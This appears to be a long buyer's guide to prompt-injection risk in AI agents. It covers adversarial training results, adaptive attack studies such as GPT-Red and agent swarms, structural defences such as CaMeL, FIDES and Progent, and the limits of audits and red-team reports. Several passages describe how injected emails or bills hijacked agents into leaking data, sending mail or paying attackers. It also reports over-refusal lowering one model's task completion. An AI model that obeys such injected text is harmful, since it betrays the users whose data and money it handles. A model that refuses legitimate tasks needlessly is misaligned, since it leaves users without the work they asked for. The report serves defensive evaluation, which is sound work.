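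Suppose the original model is 90 times more likely to give the hijacked response than the good one when it reads the attack, and 9,000 times more likely to give the good one when it doesn't. Halfway through training, the two responses are equally likely, so R, the ratio of the good response's probability to the hijacked one's, is 1. The pressure to improve further is 1 − σ(β ln(R/R₀)), where R₀ is the original model's ratio. If R₀ is 1/90, an R of 1 is good progress and the pressure is only 0.39. The pressure is 0.71 if R₀ is 9,000, because an R of 1 is still poor by comparison.

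Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks. For each training example, an attacking model proposed eight texts per round for 30 rounds, making 240 attempts on the current version of the model. A judging model scored the results, and the best text became the starting point for the next round. The researchers did this with a small model, then reused the attacks to train a larger one, Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows how often attacks on the larger model succeeded.

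| Test | Tries allowed | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 800 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Tree search (TAP) | 800 | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Attacker trained by trial and error (PISmith) | 10 | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search on agent tasks | 800 | 78.8% | 8.8% |

Across the first three attacks, the highest success rate fell from 94.0% to 13.3%. Those two figures come from different attacks, but the genetic search's success rate fell almost as far, from 93.7%. Training against stronger attacks with the old formula lowered the rate to 60.9%, and the new formula accounted for the rest of the drop.

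The first three tests used 1,024 ordinary instructions, and the last used 80 agent tasks. The attackers knew the user's request and the harmless part of the data, but could not see inside the model. The model ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the agent tests, the software repeated the user's request to the model. Every piece of outside text arrived with the correct label, so a product that labels text badly could do much worse than these results.

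The average cost of a successful attack on the agent tasks also rose, from $5.92 to $34.90. That would discourage someone sending the same email to thousands of people, but not someone who wants one company's merger plans. The attacks that still worked often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks in a separate test, the model also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

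The SecPO model stayed as useful as the original, averaging 89.1% on six ordinary tests compared with the original's 88.9%. But resistance can make a model less useful. Claude Opus 5, which has very low published attack success rates, completed only 70.0% of the tasks in a test where the agent has to act on what it reads. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and the undefended Qwen model 71.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus 5's lower score to unnecessary refusals. They were promoting their own method, though one of them now works for Anthropic, which makes Opus 5.

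### What Google learned from training Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these attacks. The researchers wrote practice conversations containing invented private data, and used automated attackers to produce thousands of texts that made the model leak it. To get good responses to train on, they added a warning to the end of the prompt and kept the responses that ignored the attack. The model then learned to respond that way without the warning.

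When Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 attacks written for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then let the attackers adapt to Gemini 2.5. One attack text made the model leak a passport number through a calendar tool in 94.6% of test conversations, hardly better than the 100% for Gemini 2.0. The researchers acknowledge that the replayed attacks alone would have led them to the wrong conclusion.

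The training had covered the email tool but not the calendar tool, and the same kind of attack succeeded only 53.6% of the time through email. This might mean the model had learned to be careful mainly with familiar tools, but the evidence is mixed, because another attack became weaker by about the same proportion on both tools. A vendor that connects a model to its own tools still can't assume the model maker's results apply to those tools.

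The researchers also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, because they followed the attacker's instructions better too.

### OpenAI's automated attackers

In December 2025 OpenAI described an attacker it had trained to hijack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker tried each draft attack in a simulator, which returned the agent's reasoning and actions, and then revised the draft. It found attacks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. In one, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and sent it to all Atlas users. The announcement doesn't give the attacks' success rates before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped.

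OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, learned by self-play, in which the attacker and the models defending against it improve together. In each round, the system chooses a task, a defending model and one place where an attacker could realistically put text, such as the body of an email (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits one. It earns a reward if the attack is valid and works. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything. With only one defender, GPT-Red tended to repeat one kind of trick, so OpenAI trained it against several.

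According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's public competition, compared with 13% for human entrants. It also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the announcement's most striking result, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. A buyer worried about attacks hidden in a stranger's email needs the results for indirect injection, which are less impressive. GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios. On sets of especially strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and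 89% of attacks. Grading errors account for some of those failures, and the tests left out the product's other defences. Even so, Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

### Google DeepMind's study of November 2026

Gray Swan's competition attacks no longer work well on the newest models. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 edition, and fewer than 1% of reused competition attacks succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built a harder test to find out whether these results meant that developers had solved the problem.

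The test has 100 invented scenarios. In each, an agent has tools from two unrelated fields, and the user's task needs only one of them. For example, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the agent record blood pressure readings in a health tracker. The attacker can change part of the last tool result the agent reads. An attack succeeds only if the agent's next step is to use the attacker's chosen tool with almost exactly the right details.

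The attackers' goals were deliberately harmless, to test a model's resistance to a stranger's instructions separately from its ability to recognise harm. A model might refuse to send out passwords because it recognises theft, yet still follow other instructions in a stranger's text. Harmless goals also have some practical relevance, since an attacker could combine routine steps such as listing, encrypting and deleting files into a ransomware attack.

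Sixteen attacking agents worked on each scenario in eight teams of two. Each agent could test 20 texts on the defending model, for 320 tries in all. The agents could see the best attempts so far, share notes with their teammates and read summaries of other teams' notes. Each team started with a strategy that had worked on an older Gemini model. The attackers could see what the defending model did, but not its reasoning.

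The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt. The weaker attackers were Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, and the strongest was Gemini 4 Argon.

| Defending model | Weaker attackers, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73–77% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70–82% | 31% | 6% |
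| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11–17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7–9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7–8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3–7% | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Vendors may choose them because they are cheap and do well on ordinary tests, but they had almost no resistance to this attack.

Against Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attackers succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320. If the later tries had been no better than the earlier ones, the formula for repeated tries would give about 26% within 320. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be partly chance, but it suggests the attackers were learning as they went.

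The attackers did much better when they could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. When they used a fixed list of strategies, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the strongest attacker through 150 tries in 34% of scenarios. When they started with an empty list and added each success to it, the figure fell to 5%. Real attackers would also keep track of what worked, so the main table may understate what a persistent group could achieve.

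Other conditions made the attacks easier than they would be on a finished product. Google switched off its defences outside the model, and the main test did not use harmful goals, which some models might have refused. A smaller test used malicious goals and ran Gemini 3.6 Flash with the outside defences on. Attackers using GLM-5.3 succeeded in only six of the 80 scenarios within 25 tries. On the main test, they succeeded against the same model in almost 90% of scenarios within 150 tries. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much the outside defences contributed.

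Kurakin and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the study can't show whether Gemini resists better than its main competitors. But Google had little to gain from reporting that its best model failed in a third of the scenarios, which makes the result more believable.

### Better resistance against better attackers

Training has made the best models much harder to hijack. Attacks that beat earlier models now regularly fail, and Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when the attackers were weaker Gemini models. Buyers can no longer assume that any crude hidden instruction will work.

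A model's resistance also depends on who attacks it. The same version of Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of the time against one attacker and 34% against a better one. A company may use a product for years while attackers get access to stronger models, so a good result at the time of purchase will gradually become less reassuring.

Defenders may have an advantage for now. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help write such attacks, while several open-weight models agree to. In Google's study, attackers using open-weight models beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries in at most about 3% of scenarios. An attacker limited to those models would therefore struggle against today's best defender. But open-weight models keep improving, and a skilled attacker may jailbreak a stronger model into helping.

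The improvement means buyers can reasonably worry less about crude attacks sent to many people, but training alone doesn't justify giving an assistant access to secrets or payments.

### When the vendor changes the model

Changing the model can undo most of this protection without visibly changing the product. If a vendor replaced Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money, the share of scenarios resisted in Google's full test would drop from 66% to 10%. Moving to a newer model from the same maker will often help, as it did with Gemini and GPT, but the vendor still has to test it.

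The vendor should repeat its adaptive test on the new model, with the product's own tools and as many tries as before. Replaying old attacks is not enough, as Google found with Gemini 2.5. The vendor should also check that the model doesn't resist attacks by refusing legitimate requests. If the vendor has retrained the model for its own purposes, it needs to test that version rather than rely on the model maker's results.

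A buyer can ask the vendor to give notice before switching models. If the vendor can switch without notice, the buyer should plan for the weakest model the vendor might use. The buyer can also ask for the name of every model that reads outside material, since a product may use a cheap model to summarise emails and a better one to answer the user. The vendor should also explain how it labels that material for each model. Even if the model stays the same, the buyer should ask for a new test when much stronger attacking models appear.

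## Judging limits on what a hijacked product can do

Ordinary software enforces a structural defence outside the model, so the defence, unlike training, doesn't weaken when the vendor switches to a cheaper model. A buyer can judge such a defence by assuming that the model is already following a stranger's instructions and working out what it could still do.

### Four common limits and how they fail

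Least privilege means giving a product only the access its task requires. An assistant that sorts invoices needs to read one mail folder and save drafts, but not to read the rest of the mailbox or send mail. This limit fails when the permitted tools are enough for the attack, as when a hijacked assistant's job already includes sending mail. It also fails when a company sets permissions once for every task the assistant might do, because the assistant can then delete files even when asked only for a summary.

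Isolated code execution means running code in a sandbox so that a mistake or an attack can't reach anything else. The sandboxes in Copilot and ChatGPT both turned out to let data out. The product also has to treat a sandbox's output as no more trustworthy than its input, which Grok failed to do.

Restricting outbound connections lets the product contact only approved destinations. When this limit fails, it is usually because an approved site forwards data elsewhere, as Bing did in the attacks on Copilot.

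Human confirmation means that the product asks the user before it acts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who face frequent requests start approving them by habit. An attacker may also make a harmful action look harmless, as in the Cursor flaw. Confirmation works better when requests are rare and each one shows the recipient, the content and where the content came from.

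### One email to each of 2,000 employees

Suppose an attacker emails 2,000 employees once each, and every message has a 0.1% chance of hijacking the recipient's assistant. The chance of at least one hijack is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. A filter that stops 90% of the messages that would have succeeded lowers the chance to 0.01% per message and about 18% overall. If the company instead skipped the filter and removed the assistant's only way to send data outside, the chance of a hijack would stay at about 86%, but a hijacked assistant couldn't send data out.

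The next table assumes that every hijacked assistant tries to leak data through that one exit. The approval row uses the 3% rate at which Claude Code users reject permission requests.

| Defence | Chance of at least one hijack | Chance of a leak through that exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 86% |
| Filter that stops 90% of successes | 18% | 18% |
| Approval before sending, with 3% of requests rejected | 86% | 86% |
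| Exit removed | 86% | 0% |
| Filter, and exit removed | 18% | 0% |

If employees approve messages out of habit, requiring their approval lowers the chance of a leak only from 86.5% to 85.6%. They would probably reject a message to an unknown address more often than that, but the company would be relying on them to notice it.

The filter's benefit also shrinks if the attacker keeps trying. Twelve monthly rounds of emails would bring the chance of a hijack back to 91% even with the filter. Repeated attempts don't make removing the exit any less effective.

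These figures treat the 2,000 messages as independent. But attackers can reuse a text that works, so they might get no hijacks at all or several hundred. The average could be the same, but the company would face a smaller chance of a much larger breach. That makes the closed exit more valuable, because it works however many assistants are hijacked.

The drawback is that the assistant can no longer answer a customer by itself or open an unfamiliar web page. It can save a draft for the employee to send, which takes a few extra seconds per message. But if the employee sends drafts without reading them, an attacker can again use the assistant to send data out. A hijacked assistant can also still write false summaries or delete mail, if it has permission to.

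### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published its Agents Rule of Two, which helps developers decide which power to remove. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes text from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but its last item also covers payments, deletions and other changes that don't send data out.

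A mail assistant can comply in several ways. It can read strangers' emails and search the mailbox if it only displays plain text. It can search the mailbox and send messages if it never reads anything from outside the company. Or it can read strangers' emails and send standard replies from a separate account that holds no private data.

Each version still carries some risk. The assistant with a separate account, for example, could send insulting replies to customers. A colleague may also forward an outsider's email, so mail from inside the company isn't always trustworthy. The rule is a good way to find the worst combinations, but following it doesn't make a product safe.

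It also matters what the vendor counts as a session. If an agent reads an attacker's web page in one session, saves part of it to memory and opens the mailbox in the next, each session may appear to follow the rule, but the attacker's text has still reached an agent with access to private data. A planted memory helped the ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT in this way. A vendor that relies on this rule should treat memories and saved files as untrusted if any of their content came from outside.

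### How CaMeL works

The Rule of Two removes a power for the whole session. CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers from Google and ETH Zurich, is instead meant to let an agent keep all three powers while preventing untrusted text from directing them. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the model that makes decisions from the model that reads untrusted text.

Suppose a user asks: "Find the amount due in the latest email from the printing company, and send it to Dana in accounts." CaMeL would handle the request like this:

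1. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the user's mail. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the amount, looks up Dana's address and sends her the amount.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a label that records where the text came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees the text.
3. A separate reading model, which has no tools, receives the email and the task of finding the amount. If the email contains hidden instructions to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, this model may well try to follow them. But all it can do is return an answer.
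4. The software stores that answer with the email's label still attached.
5. Before sending anything, the software checks the labels against a policy. Dana's address came from the user's contacts, at the user's request, so the policy allows the message.

The attacker has hijacked the reading model but can't add a step to the program or change the recipient. If the user had asked the assistant to send the amount to whoever the email names, the address would have carried the email's label, and the software would have blocked the message or asked the user to approve it.

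This is close to what parameterised queries did for databases, because the structure of the task is fixed before any untrusted text arrives. But it doesn't protect the values that fill that structure, so the reading model can still return a false amount, and Dana may pay it.

### Labels in FIDES and rules in Progent

CaMeL's fixed plan is a problem when the right action depends on what an email contains. FIDES, a Microsoft design, is more flexible. It gives each piece of data two labels (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

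Each piece of data has two labels. The first marks it as trusted or untrusted, and anything the agent derives from a mixture of the two counts as untrusted. The second lists the people who may read it, and anything derived from two sources may go only to people on both lists. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol.

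Before each action, the software can apply two rules. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if untrusted text did not influence the decision. A message may go only to people who are allowed to read its contents. The second rule alone wouldn't stop a hijack, but it would stop the hijacked agent from sending a secret to a stranger.

FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model by replacing it with a placeholder, much as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planning model read the hidden text. After it does, the software treats the model's decisions as untrusted and blocks the more dangerous actions.

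A middle way is to let the planning model see only a restricted answer from the model that reads untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, put the meeting in the calendar. A reading model without tools tells the planning model only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the date and participants, which go straight into the calendar entry. An attacker can still cause a bogus meeting, but a yes or no can't carry instructions to do something else. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their main tests, so their results don't measure how well the feature works in practice.

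Progent restricts tool calls without tracking where data came from. According to *Progent* (2025), a language model reads the user's request and writes permission rules for each tool, including the values the tool will accept. If the user asks to pay the rent, the rules might allow payment only to the landlord's account. Ordinary software then checks each tool call against the rules. A developer can add Progent to an existing agent, as a wrapper around its tools or as a proxy between the agent and its model, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require a different agent.

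*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies a weak point in how Progent updates its rules. An agent sometimes needs another tool partway through a task, so Progent lets a model loosen the rules after reading a tool's results, which can contain an attacker's text. Progent first asks the model whether an update is needed, then uses a separate prompt to write it. An attacker has to get past both steps, but both depend on a model ignoring hostile instructions.

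Progent also misses some leaks that labels would catch. If the rules let the agent email Dana, Progent can check that the message is going to Dana, but it doesn't track whether the text came from a confidential file.

### How many tasks the agents still complete

All three designs have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. With GPT-4o as the model, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and none on FIDES. The label checks explain this result, because an ordinary agent with the same checks also had no successful attacks, while FIDES without them had 21. FIDES's hidden placeholders mainly let the agent complete more tasks while the checks are on, as measured in runs without an attack.

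| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average, the basic agent completes 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completes 50% with them. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, which is true only if the basic agent has the checks on too. For a buyer replacing an unprotected agent, the relevant comparison is the fall from 84% to 50%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, made better use of the placeholders and raised the travel result from 41% to 68%.

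CaMeL's developers report that an agent using it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, as quoted in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text, which raises the running cost.

### Tests with adaptive attackers

The zeros above came from static attacks, which had also made many weak defences look strong. The study that broke twelve defences tested none of this structural kind. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly filled that gap by testing ten defences: two that add warnings or markers to the prompt, four filters, and four that limit what the agent may do.

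Their attacker used a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds. It received only the number of times the previous versions had worked, and no information about which defence was in use. The same text also had to work against several user requests, as an email or review planted in advance would. The main test covered 57 of AgentDojo's tasks and 389 combinations of task and attack.

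In the next table, the first figure in each cell is the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack. The second is the success rate of the adaptive attacks. PIGuard is a filter, and the last two columns are structural defences.

| Model | No defence | PIGuard | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% / 52.4% | 43.9% / 28.0% | 63.2% / 7.7% | 26.3% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 47.4% / 5.1% | 73.7% / 1.5% | 52.6% / 1.8% |
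| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% / 34.7% | 33.3% / 4.6% | 57.9% / 3.6% | 28.1% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% / 16.5% | 45.6% / 10.5% | 78.9% / 4.6% | 38.6% / 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 47.4% / 0.8% | 63.2% / 0.5% | 40.4% / 0.5% |

PIGuard had stopped every static attack. On GPT-4o-mini, adapting the attacks raised their success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, while the rate against Progent stayed at about 8%. In one successful attack on PIGuard, a user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had put a different account as an ordinary payment detail. The attacker had added no sentence that looked like an instruction, so the filter removed nothing and the agent paid the attacker.

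A structural defence can block an attack without recognising the text as hostile. ROPE, for example, blocks a payment if the account number came from an untrusted document rather than the user. But a genuine bill also contains an account number that the user didn't type, and the software can't tell a genuine bill from a fraudulent one, so it has to ask the user or refuse both payments.

CaMeL's few failures were all in the travel tasks. Ma and colleagues don't explain them, but Costa and colleagues had found that AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful when it has only altered text, which CaMeL doesn't try to prevent. CaMeL completed far fewer tasks here than in its developers' test, perhaps because most of these models are weaker and the office tasks were missing.

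Buyers should know that a defence can barely affect task completion on one benchmark and sharply reduce it on another. On a second benchmark, with more open-ended tasks, Progent cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%, compared with a drop of only a few points on AgentDojo. ROPE lowered it only to 43.3%, and adaptive attacks on ROPE succeeded 2.9% of the time. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on these tasks because it would have needed extensive hand-written policies. Several of them had also helped to develop ROPE, so outsiders should confirm its good results.

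Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, ran a smaller test of Progent in June 2026. They targeted its weak point with injections that presented the harmful action as a necessary step the user had already approved. If the updating model treated this claim as true, it would loosen the rules.

| Measure | No defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
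|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its softer wording persuaded the agent itself less often. If so, the result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They used one attack template and one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

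The averages also include an office suite where no attack succeeded even without a defence. On banking and Slack alone, the attack success rates were about 39%, 6% and 4%. In the office suite, Progent cut task completion from 56.3% to 28.5%, although it had no successful attacks to prevent. The protected agent also made about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

Together, the two studies suggest that adaptive attackers find structural defences harder to beat than filters. But the attackers had small budgets, and nobody has yet attacked CaMeL, FIDES or Progent with anything like the effort that broke the twelve earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues single out one untried attack as especially important, in which the attacker reaches the goal using only tools the rules already allow.

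### What these designs leave open

None of these designs can guarantee that a summary is accurate. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the reading model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person with every label correct. A stricter policy can block the agent from sending any text derived from an untrusted source, but then the agent can't send other people summaries of outside mail.

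The designs also depend on correct labels. They all treat the user's request as trusted, which is wrong if the user has pasted in text from a website. Narisetty and colleagues add that in the released version of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A safer default would treat unlabelled data as untrusted, though more tasks would fail. Costa and colleagues mention that a company could let a filter relabel untrusted documents as trusted. This would let some more tasks succeed, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the filter.

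An agent's choices can leak small amounts of information, as with the choice among fixed web addresses. If an agent contacts a supplier only when a confidential budget exceeds a certain sum, the supplier learns something about the budget from the contact alone. Labels on the message wouldn't show this leak. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two leaks of this general type.

Labels also don't correct a model's judgement. In one banking test, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious from its amount alone, without reading the description, and changed the password. This broke no rule because the agent had read nothing untrusted.

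### Whether the limits make agents useless

Critics of structural limits can point to these completion rates and argue that people buy agents to do the work that the limits prevent. A user who says "do everything on my to-do list" wants the agent to read the list and act on it. An agent that refuses, or asks for approval ten times, saves little effort.

Kolluri and colleagues accept that such defences can cut task completion by up to 30%, but argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it sets a protected agent working alone against an unprotected one that nobody would allow to work alone. Many real agents already ask for approval before they act, so a fairer test is how much each can do without asking.

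In tests on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every action with consequences completed 24.3% of the tasks without asking. Label checks raised this to 35.5%, because the agent could skip asking whenever the labels showed that an action was safe. FIDES reached 50.1%. Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model is given the rules and plans actions to avoid breaking them, reached 59.1%.

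Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a document once instead of approving each resulting action. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten. With fewer questions, users should be less likely to approve out of habit, but each mistake is more serious because a single click can authorise everything in the email. The researchers assumed that users would approve legitimate requests and stop harmful ones, so they measured how often users were interrupted but not how well they judged the requests.

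The label rules also restrict some kinds of work more than others. Costa and colleagues classify only about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as requiring the planning model to see untrusted text before it can choose its next action. The share is 5% for office tasks but over 40% for banking and Slack. A capable model could in principle complete the other four fifths with the rules on. A buyer can sort a week of its own tasks in the same way, since AgentDojo isn't a sample of any company's real work.

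Some of the tasks that these limits rule out are also the most dangerous, because they let outside content decide what the agent does. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, Ma and colleagues' static attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user had left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 43.3% where the user had specified the action and all its details.

A product without structural limits isn't guaranteed to be useful either. In Ma and colleagues' main test, the PIGuard filter reduced the number of tasks every model completed by more than Progent did.

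The objection is still strong for open-ended work, where Progent left agents almost unable to finish anything. A company that needs such an agent can split the work between two agents. The first reads outside material and produces a draft or a list, which an employee checks before the second acts on it. This is slower than full automation, but the employee makes one considered decision when it matters.

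### Restricted modes in products

Products already include simpler limits that cover one tool or one way of working. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat in the programming editor Visual Studio Code can read files by itself but needs the user's approval for other actions. The background tools in OpenAI's Dots are read-only, and ChatGPT and Claude limit which web addresses they open.

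The label "read-only" can be misleading, because opening a web page counts as reading but also sends a request to whoever runs the site. Rovo leaked confidential text this way. A read-only mode protects private data only if it also limits where those requests can go.

A buyer should find out whether software enforces the mode or the vendor has only instructed the model to follow it. The buyer should also check whether the mode covers memory, scheduled tasks and connected apps, and whether an employee can switch it off. The simplest test is to switch on the mode and ask the assistant to send a harmless file to an outside address. If it sends the file, an attacker who hijacks the assistant may be able to send files out too.

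## Asking for evidence from outside: certificates, audits, red-team reports and law

A buyer can check in a few minutes whether a restricted mode lets a file leave the company, but few can spend weeks attacking a product and revising each attack. Buyers therefore depend on other people's tests for most of what they need to know. Vendors offer certificates, audit reports, red-team summaries and statements of legal compliance, but many of these are written by people who never tried to hijack the product.

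### What makes evidence count

Suppose a vendor claims that no email from outside the company can make its assistant send data out while web access is switched off. How well a document supports that claim depends on six conditions:

- The claim is precise enough for a test to disprove it.
- The document describes the attacker: what they know, where they can place text and how many tries they have.
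- The testers could adapt their attacks to the defences, and can publish what they found even if the vendor objects.
- They attacked the version that customers use, with its normal tools, filters and settings.
- Someone repeats the test when the vendor changes the model, the tools or the permissions.
- The vendor loses something, such as money or a contract, if the claim turns out to be false.

A vendor that can choose which security review to publish can often show a clean report for a flawed product. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a serious weakness in a product. If the vendor commissions five independent reviews, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A buyer should ask how many reviews the vendor commissioned as well as what the most favourable one found.

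### What certificates examine

Business customers often begin by asking for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, such as closing the accounts of departing staff. The firm uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also samples records to check whether the controls worked over a period of months.

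The company writes the system description and chooses its own controls. The criteria don't require the auditor to send the assistant a hostile email. The report can also exclude suppliers, so a vendor that rents its model from another company may have a clean report that doesn't cover the model maker. A buyer should read the system description, the list of excluded suppliers and the exceptions (controls that failed when the auditor checked them).

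ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Certifiers check that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and effects on people, chosen controls and set up regular reviews. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate, so a company could record prompt injection as a risk, name the person responsible, accept the remaining risk and still be certified.

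A company that holds both documents could therefore still release a mail assistant with all of EchoLeak's flaws. The documents are better evidence about ordinary security failures. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces a second compromise of that package, in October 2026, to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May. An auditor who checked how the company stored and replaced its keys might have caught that.

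Buyers also have to trust the people behind the certificate. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that in March 2026 an anonymous article accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of producing identical audit reports and fabricating evidence of security controls. Delve disputes the allegations and says the reports look alike because they follow standard industry templates. Several customers, including Lovable, announced moves to competitors, which shows they were worried but doesn't prove the allegations.

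Whatever the truth about Delve, a buyer can easily check a few things in any SOC 2 report. The firm that signed it should hold an accounting licence and be willing to confirm that it issued the report. Much of the report will normally use standard wording, but the system description and test results should be specific to the vendor.

### Red-team reports

Red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system or paying others to do so, is closer to what the buyer needs. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), all at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether it was a "silver bullet or security theater". They examined six exercises with public reports. Five tested single systems: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference, where visitors attacked several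 models.

All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only three shared examples of their findings, although one of those published a full set of 38,961 attacks. The reports often didn't explain what the developer had done about the problems, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the fixes were adequate.

The choice of testers affected the findings. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the other exercises lasted six or seven months. The crowdworkers and visitors tended to stay with subjects where a harmful answer was easy to get, which left harder risks untested. Feffer and colleagues also noted that conflicting interests may keep a company's own team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an outside team might recommend it but could not enforce it.

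The researchers then classified 104 papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks. Of these, 69 (about two thirds) dealt only with risks whose seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and so had nothing to do with leaks. Another 19 dealt only with behaviour that nobody would defend, such as revealing private information, 14 covered both, and two covered neither. Similarly, a vendor can truthfully advertise months of red-teaming even if nobody checked whether an email from a stranger could make the product leak a customer's data.

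Feffer and colleagues concluded that red-teaming is useful as one kind of evaluation among several. Every exercise had found problems that more systematic methods seemed to miss. But they thought that offering it as the answer to every worry about safety "verges on security theater", and warned that it could become an "approval-stamping process". They wanted every report to state at least four things:

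- the resources the exercise used
- whether it succeeded by goals set in advance
- what the developer changed as a result
- what other evaluations the system had been through

They also drew up questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise. A buyer could ask several of these, such as which version the testers attacked, which safeguards were already in place, and whether the testers' time and computing power matched a real attacker's.

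The study's six exercises are not a representative sample, and companies may have done more than they disclosed. The researchers looked mainly at tests of models, and the exercises took place before companies gave assistants access to mailboxes and payments as widely as they do now.

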